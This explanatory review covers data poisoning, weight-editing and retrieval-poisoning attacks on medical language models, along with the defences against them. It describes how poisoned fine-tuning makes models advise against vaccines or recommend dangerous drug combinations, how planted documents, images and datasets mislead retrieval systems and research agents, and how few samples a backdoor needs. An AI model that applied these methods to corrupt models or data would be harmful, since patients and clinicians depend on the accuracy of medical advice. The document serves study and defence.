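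The models were asked to advise each patient on COVID-19 vaccination, suggest a diagnosis and drugs, and list the tests the patient needed. The researchers generated a normal answer and a harmful one for every patient note. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin (a pair that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered unnecessary scans. The researchers produced these answers by adding a malicious instruction to the prompt, but they left that instruction out of the fine-tuning data, so the model learned to give the harmful answer to an ordinary question.

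The table compares models fine-tuned on normal answers with models fine-tuned on harmful ones, using the 200 test notes.

| Model | Vaccine recommended, clean | Vaccine recommended, poisoned | Dangerous drug pair, clean | Dangerous drug pair, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
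| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 91.0% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

The poisoned GPT-4o also recommended an MRI scan for 97.0% of patients, compared with 45.5% for the clean version. CT recommendations rose less, from 75.0% to 92.0%, partly because the clean model already recommended CT scans for most patients. The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, which differ considerably from hospital discharge notes.

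The models gave reasons for these answers. When arguing against a vaccine, for example, a model would explain how the vaccine might worsen the patient's existing illness. Yang and colleagues found that models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A patient might miss these errors, which a specialist would probably catch.

Even fine-tuning on normal answers changed some recommendations a great deal. It raised the share of patients for whom Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine from 8.0% to 86.6%. A hospital therefore could not conclude that someone had poisoned the data just because its model's advice changed after fine-tuning.

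The effect grew with the share of harmful answers in the training set. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at about 75%, while for vaccines and ultrasound it kept rising. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack needs a substantial number of poisoned samples. The attacker they consider fine-tunes a model and then distributes it, and so can make every training answer false. A clerk who could alter only a few records would have much less effect.

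### Why false reasoning does more damage than a wrong answer

In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls less of the data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical licensing questions from the Chinese version of MedQA. Their target was fever, a word that appeared in 183 of the 3,426 test questions.

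They first mixed 125 corrupted fever questions with 2,000 correct questions on other subjects. In one version, they replaced the right answer with a random wrong one. In others, they had a language model swap the diseases, symptoms or organs in the question so that the listed answer became wrong. Neither method lowered accuracy on fever questions, which was 79.8% before fine-tuning, 79.8% with the random answers and between 80.3% and 82.0% with the swaps.

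The next experiment used 125 false samples, each with a short explanation for the wrong answer, and 1,300 correct samples on other subjects. Accuracy on fever questions fell to 71.6%. Fine-tuning on the correct samples alone had left it at 79.2%, so the false samples account for nearly all of the drop.

One poisoned question is about which fever pattern is most typical of typhoid. The correct answer is continued fever, in which the temperature stays high. The poisoned answer is remittent fever, in which the temperature swings widely, and the accompanying explanation is that bacterial toxins cause these swings by upsetting the body's temperature control.

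Without the explanation, the model learns only to choose a different letter after that particular question. Xie and colleagues call this "spot-to-spot" poisoning because it alters just one of the huge number of links the model learned in pretraining. Random wrong answers also share no pattern, so the model has little to learn from them beyond the individual questions. An explanation gives the model many more tokens to predict, which together form a general claim about toxins and body temperature. That claim also applies to other infections, so learning it can change answers to questions that look nothing like the original.

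This account is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. At test time the model had to give its answer letter first, and the researchers scored only that letter. The false explanations must therefore have changed the model's immediate choice of answer, and the test does not show how the model would have reasoned in writing.

The comparison between the two kinds of poison is also flawed because false samples made up about 6% of the data in the first experiment and 8.8% in the second. Xie and colleagues' other results suggest that this share matters. When they kept the 125 false explanations but doubled the correct samples to 2,600, fever accuracy was 78.7%, barely below the original. With 250 false explanations and the same 2,600 correct samples, it fell to 72.7%. An exact comparison would use the same questions and the same share of poison, with and without explanations.

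The number of poisoned samples mattered too. Halving both kinds of sample, to 63 false and 650 correct, kept the share of poison the same, but accuracy fell only to 77.1%. Adding many more false samples made the attack less selective. With 500 false and 1,300 correct samples, accuracy fell to 66.1% on fever and 71.1% on everything else, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

Correct samples on the targeted topic weakened the attack. In the formula at the start of this section, they raise $n$, the number of true continuations. Xie and colleagues kept the total at 1,300 correct samples and varied how many were about fever. With 100 correct fever samples, accuracy on fever questions was 72.7%, and with 400 it was 75.4%. The recovery was gradual and incomplete, even though correct fever samples outnumbered false ones by more than three to one. A hospital therefore has some protection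 on topics that its fine-tuning data cover well, and less on rare diseases with few correct examples.

These differences are small. The drop from 79.8% to 71.6% is 15 questions out of 183, and a score from so few questions is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The unmodified model scored 77.6% on fever when the team reran it on different graphics cards. A second experiment, on inflammation, provides stronger evidence because it had 577 test questions. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 80.6% with 250 false samples.

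The attack had no visible effect on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which scored about 66% on fever questions whether or not its training data was poisoned. Xie and colleagues suggest that this model had so little medical knowledge that the correct information in the training data offset the false information.

### Why medical exam scores barely move

Developers commonly test medical language models on multiple-choice exams. Alber and colleagues used five: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and two medical sections of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five.

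Damage to one topic, like damage to one small group of patients, barely changes average accuracy. Fever questions made up 5.3% of Xie and colleagues' test set, so an 8.2-point drop on those questions alone would lower overall accuracy by 0.4 points. In their experiment, overall accuracy fell by 3.5 points because the poisoned samples also lowered accuracy on other subjects.

A drop of that size still would not show that a model had been poisoned, because correct data can also lower scores. In another of their tests, fine-tuning on 2,000 entirely correct samples with longer explanations lowered the overall score from 80.0% to 72.7%. Fine-tuning on new material can make a model lose some of what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

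To test what an exam can miss, Tian and Rizoiu trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,800 documents about the spleen. One copy's documents correctly said that the spleen is on the left side of the body, and the other's said that it is on the right. The two sets of documents matched in length and vocabulary. The researchers also trained both copies on the same 1,200 documents that did not mention the spleen. Afterwards, the copy trained on the false statement preferred the false answer on all 12 of their test prompts about the spleen's position.

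On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the copy trained on the false claim scored 69.3% and the truthful copy 69.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The original model scored 77.4% before the extra training. A developer who compared the poisoned copy only with the original would see a large drop, but nearly all of it came from the extra training rather than the false claim.

Only six of the exam's 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and two of those ask where it is. The poisoned model answered both correctly. A model can therefore pick the right option in an exam and still favour the false claim when it completes a sentence, so adding a few more spleen questions might not have exposed the problem.

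The exam results of Alber and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters and relatively little training, so it probably guessed on many licensing questions, and poisoning cannot lower a score that is already close to chance. Yang and colleagues' test avoids this problem because GPT-4o scored about 80% on MedQA.

The researchers compared clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three exams for each of the three tasks and described the differences as negligible. That description fits seven of the nine comparisons. In the other two, the poisoned model scored noticeably lower, by 3.7 percentage points on MedMCQA after the vaccine attack and by 6.5 on PubMedQA after the drug attack. Each gap is more than three times its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary with another sample of questions. Even these losses are far smaller than the change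 in the model's medical advice.

### From a false fact to a wrong decision

A doctor may never ask a model where the spleen is, but may ask it to interpret an injury on the patient's left side. A planted falsehood about the spleen's location matters if it carries over into that task. Tian and Rizoiu studied this kind of carryover with a game about capital cities, which let them trace each decision back to a fact.

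In the game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. A rule then uses the answers to choose one of eight cities. The rule never changes, so any change in the choice must come from the model's answers. The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each targeted capital, and matching models on true statements.

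When tested directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, they chose it 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthful models. They also chose other wrong cities more often, and their overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may select a third city that best matches the mixture.

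A correct answer to a direct question did not guarantee a sound decision either. With 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

The wording of a request can also determine whether a poisoned model states a falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu asked one poisoned model for the currency of Chile's capital, and it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Only four of their prompts met the conditions for this test, so the result shows that the effect can happen but not how often.

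The researchers then tried to correct a poisoned model by training it on the true capitals. When false statements had replaced all the true ones in the earlier training, the corrected model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the model won only 10.8% of games, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. An unpoisoned model given the same extra training won 88.4%. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, the corrected model still won 82.7%. This case is closer to web data, where an attacker can add false pages but cannot delete the true ones. The 10.8% result also comes from a single small model.

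Another experiment used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the false figure of 183.

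A check that looked only for the number would have missed more than half of the false answers. Similarly, a hospital that searched a model's output for one wrong dose might miss a broader false claim that the drug is safe in large amounts. But Tian and Rizoiu did not test medical decisions, and they used a lot of false text, which made up about 35% of all training tokens in some of the capital experiments.

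### Changing the weights directly

An attacker with access to a finished model can plant a false fact without any training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this by editing a single layer, about 1.1% of a model's weights. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but the result is similar.

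The method treats part of the layer as a lookup table. A subject such as insulin produces a list of numbers $k$, the key, and the weight matrix $W$ turns it into another list $Wk$, the value, which carries what the model associates with insulin. The attacker works out a new value $v^{\text{adv}}$ that would make the model say insulin treats low blood sugar, when in fact it treats high blood sugar. The edited matrix is

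$$W^{*} = W + \frac{(v^{\text{adv}} - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k},$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary. Multiplying $W^{*}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^{\text{adv}}$. For a key that has little in common with insulin's, the added term is close to zero, so the model's other knowledge stays mostly the same.

Han and colleagues tested the method with 1,025 false biomedical statements on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. After the edits, the models gave the false completions much more often, even when the researchers reworded the prompts, but they predicted ordinary text as well as before. The edits also worked better than fine-tuning on the false statements and interfered less with unrelated answers.

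Exams can reveal such edits if they cover the altered facts. The researchers wrote 1,048 false statements based on US medical licensing questions and used them to edit Llama-3 8B, which then changed its answer on 36.0% of the questions. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would choose facts that the usual exams don't cover.

### How far the results apply to current medical AI

In these experiments, attackers with more control over training broadly did more damage. Alber and colleagues poisoned 0.001% of the pretraining text and raised the rate of harmful answers by a few percentage points. Xie and colleagues' attacker supplied 8.8% of a fine-tuning set and lowered accuracy on one topic by about eight points. Yang and colleagues' attacker could write every answer and reversed the model's advice for most patients. The outcomes are too different to fit on a single dose-response curve, but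 they suggest that a tampered fine-tuning set or a model from an unknown supplier is a greater risk to a hospital than the same amount of false text on the web.

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, and most of the models they did test were small. Alber and colleagues' largest had 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 105 billion tokens, while the largest LLaMA 2 model, released in 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which was much more capable, but they used its May 2024 version. They found that newer models were no more resistant than older ones, so later models may also be vulnerable.

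The pretraining result is also based on short passages written by models that had not yet been trained to hold a conversation. Developers of medical chatbots add further training on answers that people rate highly, and many let the model look up sources. Either step might remove a planted claim or only stop it from appearing in answers to simple questions. None of these researchers measured how often a doctor or patient would have acted on the false advice.

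## Can false sources mislead a medical AI without entering its training data?

With retrieval-augmented generation, a false document can change a medical chatbot's answer without any training, because the model reads it along with the question. The process has four steps:

1. A user asks a question, $q$.
2. A program called a retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, $E(q)$, and compares it with the lists it has already computed for every document in the collection.
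3. The retriever returns the $k$ documents whose lists are most similar to the question's. Five is a common choice for $k$.
4. The language model receives the question and these documents as one text and writes an answer.

An attacker has to get a false document into the top $k$ search results and then get the model to rely on it. The size of the collection matters little. Suppose only six of the two million documents in a hospital's collection discuss a rare drug interaction. If $k$ is five, a planted document about that interaction has to outrank only two of the six.

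A planted document can affect answers as soon as the system indexes it, while a false article in pretraining data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. The planted document affects only answers to questions that retrieve it, but it can reach every system that searches the same collection. It is also easier to remove, because a hospital can delete it from its own collection before the next answer, whereas a model trained on false text needs further training or repair. False pages on the open web are harder to remove because the hospital does not control them.

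### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not passed peer review) about it, starting in early 2024. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

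The preprints contained obvious jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalled that when she described the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented condition, after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

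She says the texts could have reached the chatbots through training data or live web access. The short delay suggests live search, since developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model. *Bixonimania* (2024), one of the preprints, cannot explain the April answers because the server posted it on 6 May 2024, under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep.

An article in a peer-reviewed journal later cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The preprint server withdrew the May paper on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it.

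A hospital can avoid much of this by letting its system search only approved sources. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) think this may help, but they want hospitals to test whether the search finds the right documents, the sources are current and the citations support the answers. Peer review can miss false sources, as the journal citation of bixonimania shows. A strict list of sources will also tend to lag behind the evidence on new drugs.

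### One abstract among 3.8 million papers

Researchers had already shown that a single false paper could distort a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets such as "drug, treats, disease". One program extracts these triplets from medical papers, and a second uses them to rank drugs by relevance to a disease. Scientists use the rankings to decide which drugs to study.

In 2024 Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, built such a graph from 3,818,528 papers. It covered 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. They tested three ranking methods, one of which, DistMult, gives every drug, disease and type of link its own list of numbers and computes

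$$\text{score} = \sum_i h_i\, r_i\, t_i,$$

where $h$ is the drug's list, $r$ the link's and $t$ the disease's. The method adjusts the numbers until the links in the graph score highly. If a drug has hundreds of links, one more barely changes its numbers, but a drug with only two links can move a long way. This fits the team's finding that rare and new drugs were easier to promote. The attack takes effect only when someone updates the graph and refits these numbers, so it is slower than planting a document for a chatbot to find.

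The researchers first added one false link directly to the graph. The share of promoted drugs that ranked first for the target disease rose from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%.

The researchers then tried to add a missing link by writing a false abstract. Their system, Scorpius, chooses a link that would raise the drug's ranking without looking suspicious, has ChatGPT write an abstract that implies it, and rewrites the abstract with a biomedical language model. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, a single abstract moved the pair from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

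The team also built a classifier that removes suspicious links before the ranking. The promoted drugs rose much less at its strictest setting, but stricter settings remove more links, presumably including true ones. GPT-4 was poor at identifying the false papers, and 78.2% of them passed even a stringent check.

A graph built from preprints was easier to poison than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. The researchers mixed the false abstracts into their own copy of the literature, so they did not test whether a preprint server would accept the abstracts. In the bixonimania case, at least one server accepted far less convincing material.

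### Poisoned scans and reports

Some medical systems search with an image. A doctor submits a chest X-ray, the retriever finds the most similar X-ray in a collection, and the model reads that X-ray's report. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues attacked such systems without knowing which images users would submit.

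Chest X-rays look much alike, so a search can easily return other images instead of a planted one. The attackers used a sample of the collection's images to divide the collection into 40 clusters. They then altered one image per cluster until the retriever placed it close to the cluster's centre, changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. In one example, this raised the share of searches that returned the image in the top five from 0.01% to 5%. The 40 planted images made up less than 1% of each collection.

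They also had GPT-5 rewrite the attached reports to include mistakes that a doctor could plausibly make. A blatant error would conflict with what the model reading the reports had learned in training, and that model might ignore it. The rewrites changed "massive" to "moderate", replaced viral pneumonia with pulmonary oedema, which can look similar on an X-ray, or postponed an urgent CT scan by six months.

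The tests covered five models and five datasets, two of chest X-rays and three of tissue images. The table gives results for multiple-choice questions about MIMIC chest X-rays and for naming tissue types in the CRC100k dataset. Its scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result, and the poisoned scores are averages over two retrievers.

| Model | X-ray questions, no retrieval | X-ray questions, clean sources | X-ray questions, poisoned sources | Tissue types, no retrieval | Tissue types, clean sources | Tissue types, poisoned sources |
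|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 93.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 71.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 34.0 | 52.7 | 42.8 | 54.3 | 90.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude-4.5 | 59.3 | 66.4 | 58.4 | 12.4 | 76.4 | 66.2 |
| LLaVA-Med | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 21.3 | 69.4 | 59.8 |

On the X-ray questions, the poisoned sources removed most or all of the benefit of retrieval for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5 scored lower than it did with no sources. On the tissue-type questions, every model lost at least nine points but still scored far higher than it did without retrieval. LLaVA-Med, a small medical model, scored close to chance on the X-ray questions under every condition, so the attack could barely lower its score.

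On a third task, yes-or-no questions about MIMIC X-rays, GPT-5's score fell from 73.2 to 65.1, which corresponds to a drop from about 87% to 83% correct answers. Across all models and tasks, the average loss was 8.78%.

The averages include many questions for which the search returned only genuine reports. When the search returned a poisoned report, GPT-5 did no better than chance on questions about tissue types. But those images may have been harder than average, so the false text may not account for the whole drop.

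The researchers tried three filters on the collection before the search. One removed images that were unusually similar to others or unusually isolated, another did the same for reports, and the third removed pairs in which the image and the report did not match. None noticeably reduced how often the search returned poisoned entries.

### Filtering after the search

Another approach is to inspect the few documents that a search returns. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that several of them were planted as a coordinated group. An attacker who wants to dominate the results may plant five texts containing the same false claim, and these tend to resemble one another more closely than legitimate documents do.

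GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-identical copies and sorts the rest into groups by similarity. It then gives each group of at least three documents a suspicion score,

$$S = r \cdot \log(n+1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $r$ is the group's relevance to the question, $n$ is the number of documents in it, $\sigma$ is their average distance from the group's centre, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score.

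Jiao and colleagues tested a defence called GuardRAG on three sets of general-knowledge questions, with five poisoned documents per question. It cut the share of questions to which GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer from 23–40% to 0–8%, and accuracy rose on all three sets. An attacker who knew about the defence and spread out the false documents did better, succeeding 23% of the time against a weaker model, Llama-2-13B. The success rate against that model without a defence was 77%.

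GuardRAG can also delete good evidence. Its accuracy fell from 90% on clean documents to 72% when the researchers added honest documents that paraphrased one another. Medical guidelines, reviews and textbooks often restate the same advice in different words, so GuardRAG could be most likely to discard sources on questions where doctors agree. It also ignores groups of one or two documents, so a single false document would get through.

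The filter in *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer from all five retrieved documents, then five more times, leaving out a different document each time. It removes the document whose absence changes the answer most or notably raises the model's confidence. This takes six runs per question before the final answer, so it is slow and expensive unless the operator can run them in parallel.

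The filter reduced attack success to zero in every completed test on general-knowledge questions, with 5% to 30% of the data poisoned. But the false passages were fairly simple rewrites, and the researchers did not test the stronger published attacks. The filter also has a weakness opposite to GuardRAG's. If three planted documents agree, leaving out one may barely change the answer. If only one honest document contains the right answer, leaving it out changes the answer a great deal, so the filter may remove it.

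Neither team measured attack success on medical questions. Kumar and colleagues used a medical collection, NFCorpus, only in a supporting analysis of whether their signals could tell poisoned documents from clean ones.

### Planted datasets

AI systems can also search for data and analyse it themselves. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether a false dataset could mislead an AI system doing research for an honest scientist. They downloaded real datasets on five non-medical topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, altered them to support a false conclusion, and uploaded each one to a data-sharing site with a misleading description.

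The researchers ran 450 trials with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, without warning the systems about the planted data. The systems retrieved the false dataset in 84.2% of runs and presented its false findings without any caveat in 49.6%. They flagged a problem with the data in only 6% of runs, usually citing poor methods rather than manipulation.

In 71 runs the system never retrieved the planted dataset. Some searches, such as "fertility", were so broad that the dataset was lost among the results, and others were too narrow to match it. The attack failed in another 112 runs even though the system had retrieved the dataset, often because the system judged it unsuitable for the research question. The system very rarely detected the manipulation outright.

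More demanding instructions also helped, mainly by changing what the systems retrieved and used. When the researchers asked for a critical analysis, the share of runs that reached a false conclusion fell from 61.3% to 26.7%, but the systems were not significantly better at spotting the manipulation. In some runs they questioned the genuine dataset, because the false dataset's description criticised the genuine one's methods.

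The retrieval rate might be lower on the open web, because Gyevnár and colleagues gave the systems a search tool that could find the datasets and told the systems to try it first. The researchers kept the datasets private to avoid spreading false data.

The researchers then tested two defences in another 450 runs. When instructed to behave like a rigorous scientist, the system still presented false findings without a caveat in 16.7% of runs. A more structured audit reduced this to zero. The system had to look for papers that cited the dataset, check its downloads and ratings, search for statistical anomalies, compare it with related datasets and consider whether someone had tampered with it. With this audit, the system flagged the planted data in 77.3% of runs, but it also advised against using genuine datasets in three cases, a false-alarm rate of 2%.

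Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that models may have firmer prior knowledge of medicine, which could make them harder to mislead, but that false data may be harder to spot in specialised fields. In the audit, comparison with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, but for a rare disease there may be no second dataset to compare.

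## How hard would a real attack be, and has one happened?

In most of the experiments above, the researchers inserted the poisoned data themselves. A real attacker would have to make enough of it, get it past the people and programs that clean the data, and have a reason to choose poisoning over easier ways of harming a hospital.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor take?

Researchers have often measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which makes large datasets look safe. If a backdoor required poisoning 0.1% of the data, an attacker targeting a training set of 260 billion tokens would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

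This assumption is badly wrong for at least one kind of backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text.

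The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up this share of the training data:

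$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times higher, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

Clean examples do little to weaken a trigger that never appears in them, as in the toy X-ray model. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any dilution by clean data.

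Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They gave a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

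### Why 250 documents may not plant a medical falsehood

Journalists now repeat this result as a general rule. Anand (2026) tells businesses in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. But in the main experiment, an odd phrase made the model produce gibberish, which any doctor would notice.

A false belief about a drug is more dangerous than an invented trigger and probably harder to plant, because it has to compete with true statements. The training data may contain many thousands of true statements about a common drug but none about an invented trigger, so a few poisoned documents can have a large effect on how a model responds to the trigger.

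The medical experiments fit this account. When Xie and colleagues attacked a model's knowledge of fever, the ratio of false to correct samples mattered as well as the number of false ones. They argue that a model can form a new association with a strange trigger without interference, whereas its training data already contained a great deal about fever. Inflammation, which the model had learned better, was harder to attack, and 125 false explanations lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, about a third of the drop on fever.

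Yang and colleagues also needed a substantial share of harmful answers, and Alber and colleagues' 2,000 false articles had only a small effect. None of these teams tested a fixed number of false samples across many dataset sizes, so nobody knows exactly how the number required for medical claims grows with dataset size.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes has less of this protection, because fine-tuning is often the last training the model gets. The Llama result may therefore matter more to hospitals than the better-known result about 250 web documents.

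### Does planted text reach the training set?

Someone who posts false text on the web cannot choose which pages a developer collects or keeps. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

The researchers first looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in their own copies of these pages with short questions and answers. The program that converts web pages to plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

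The last figure comes from the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. These filters discard pages that break simple rules on length or repetition, are not in English, or score low on quality. They kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and a similar share, 7.2%, of the pages with the original comments, so they mostly removed poor pages and did not target the poisoned ones.

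If each page has a 0.13% chance of entering the training set, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones in. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for lower odds, and they consider this feasible with automated posting.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 successful comments, based on the same figures. But the simulation left out moderators and spam filters, which would delete some comments before a crawler arrived. The estimate also depends on a single set of data filters, and a commercial developer may use stricter ones.

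These odds and the 250-document result don't together show that 6,300 comments could plant a backdoor, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the other study averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish. Developers also sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attack, which needs the fewest documents, but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

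False claims are more likely to survive into a finished assistant, but their effect there looks weak so far. In one study, researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. They used three pairs of companies, including Pfizer and Moderna, with claims about their vaccines. With 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5% without poisoning. After clean fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

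For that model, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of typical length. The larger models also retained less of the effect after fine-tuning than the smallest one did. But all of these models are tiny by current standards, and a preference between two brands is easier to measure than a belief about a dose.

Attackers cannot poison the data by planting text in online adverts, because crawlers such as Common Crawl save the page before the advert loads. Wikipedia is more vulnerable. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier version of the open dataset.

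### Who could reach a hospital's data?

Scans and patient records are not on the open web, so an attacker needs a job with access to them or a way to create them. Abtahi and colleagues, led from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, examined who might have that access. They reviewed 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 and used the results to build eight attack scenarios. They did not attack any real or test system.

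The typical attacker in the team's scenarios is an insider with routine access to the data. The scenarios fall into four groups, and the team rated its confidence in each.

| Group | Scenario | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | X-ray model misses pneumonia in some patient groups | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
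| Model type | Language model favours certain medicines | Insider who can submit feedback on its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Model type | Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Infrastructure | Pathology model shared by several hospitals misclassifies rare cancers | One compromised hospital | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Infrastructure | Fake patients feed scripted histories to an AI scribe | Coordinated group | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
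| Scarce resources | Transplant model favours certain centres or patients | Insider at the organ allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Scarce resources | Crisis triage model gives some groups lower priority | Insider with access to past crisis records | Over 1 year | Low |
| Supply chain | Medical foundation model carries a backdoor into 50–200 institutions | State, vendor insider or competitor | Over 1 year | Medium |

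None of the eight scenarios has a high rating, which the team reserves for those directly supported by studies relevant to health care. "Medium" means the support comes from similar studies in other fields.

The detection times are the team's own judgment, since there are no known cases to measure them from. They also vary within the paper, from 6–12 months in the summary to more than two years elsewhere. For transplants, Abtahi and colleagues mention a real bias that lasted for decades. A race-adjusted formula for kidney function delayed Black patients' access to transplant assessment until its removal in 2022. But doctors could always read that formula, so how long medicine tolerated its visible bias is a poor guide to how long hidden tampering would go unnoticed.

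### Where does "100 to 500 samples" come from?

According to Abtahi and colleagues, 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, whatever the size of its dataset. Much of the evidence comes from outside medicine. The experiments they cite for language models in "clinical documentation and diagnosis" used standard language datasets, and those they list under medical imaging mostly used everyday pictures, with some medical images.

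The medical experiments described earlier used a wider range of poisoned samples, from eight images in the experiment by Hanif and colleagues, where the attacker also controlled the training, to roughly 2,500 skin photographs in the one by Feng and colleagues. A few hundred samples could plausibly be enough for a distinctive trigger, but that number does not hold for medical AI in general.

### How realistic are the insider, the fake patients and the vendor?

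An insider could produce a few hundred samples, since altering one scan per working day would add up to about 250 in a year. Using them to corrupt the model is harder, because a technician usually cannot change the labels and would need a clean-label attack or access to the label file. If the hospital uses a finished commercial product and sends no scans back to the vendor, the technician cannot influence training.

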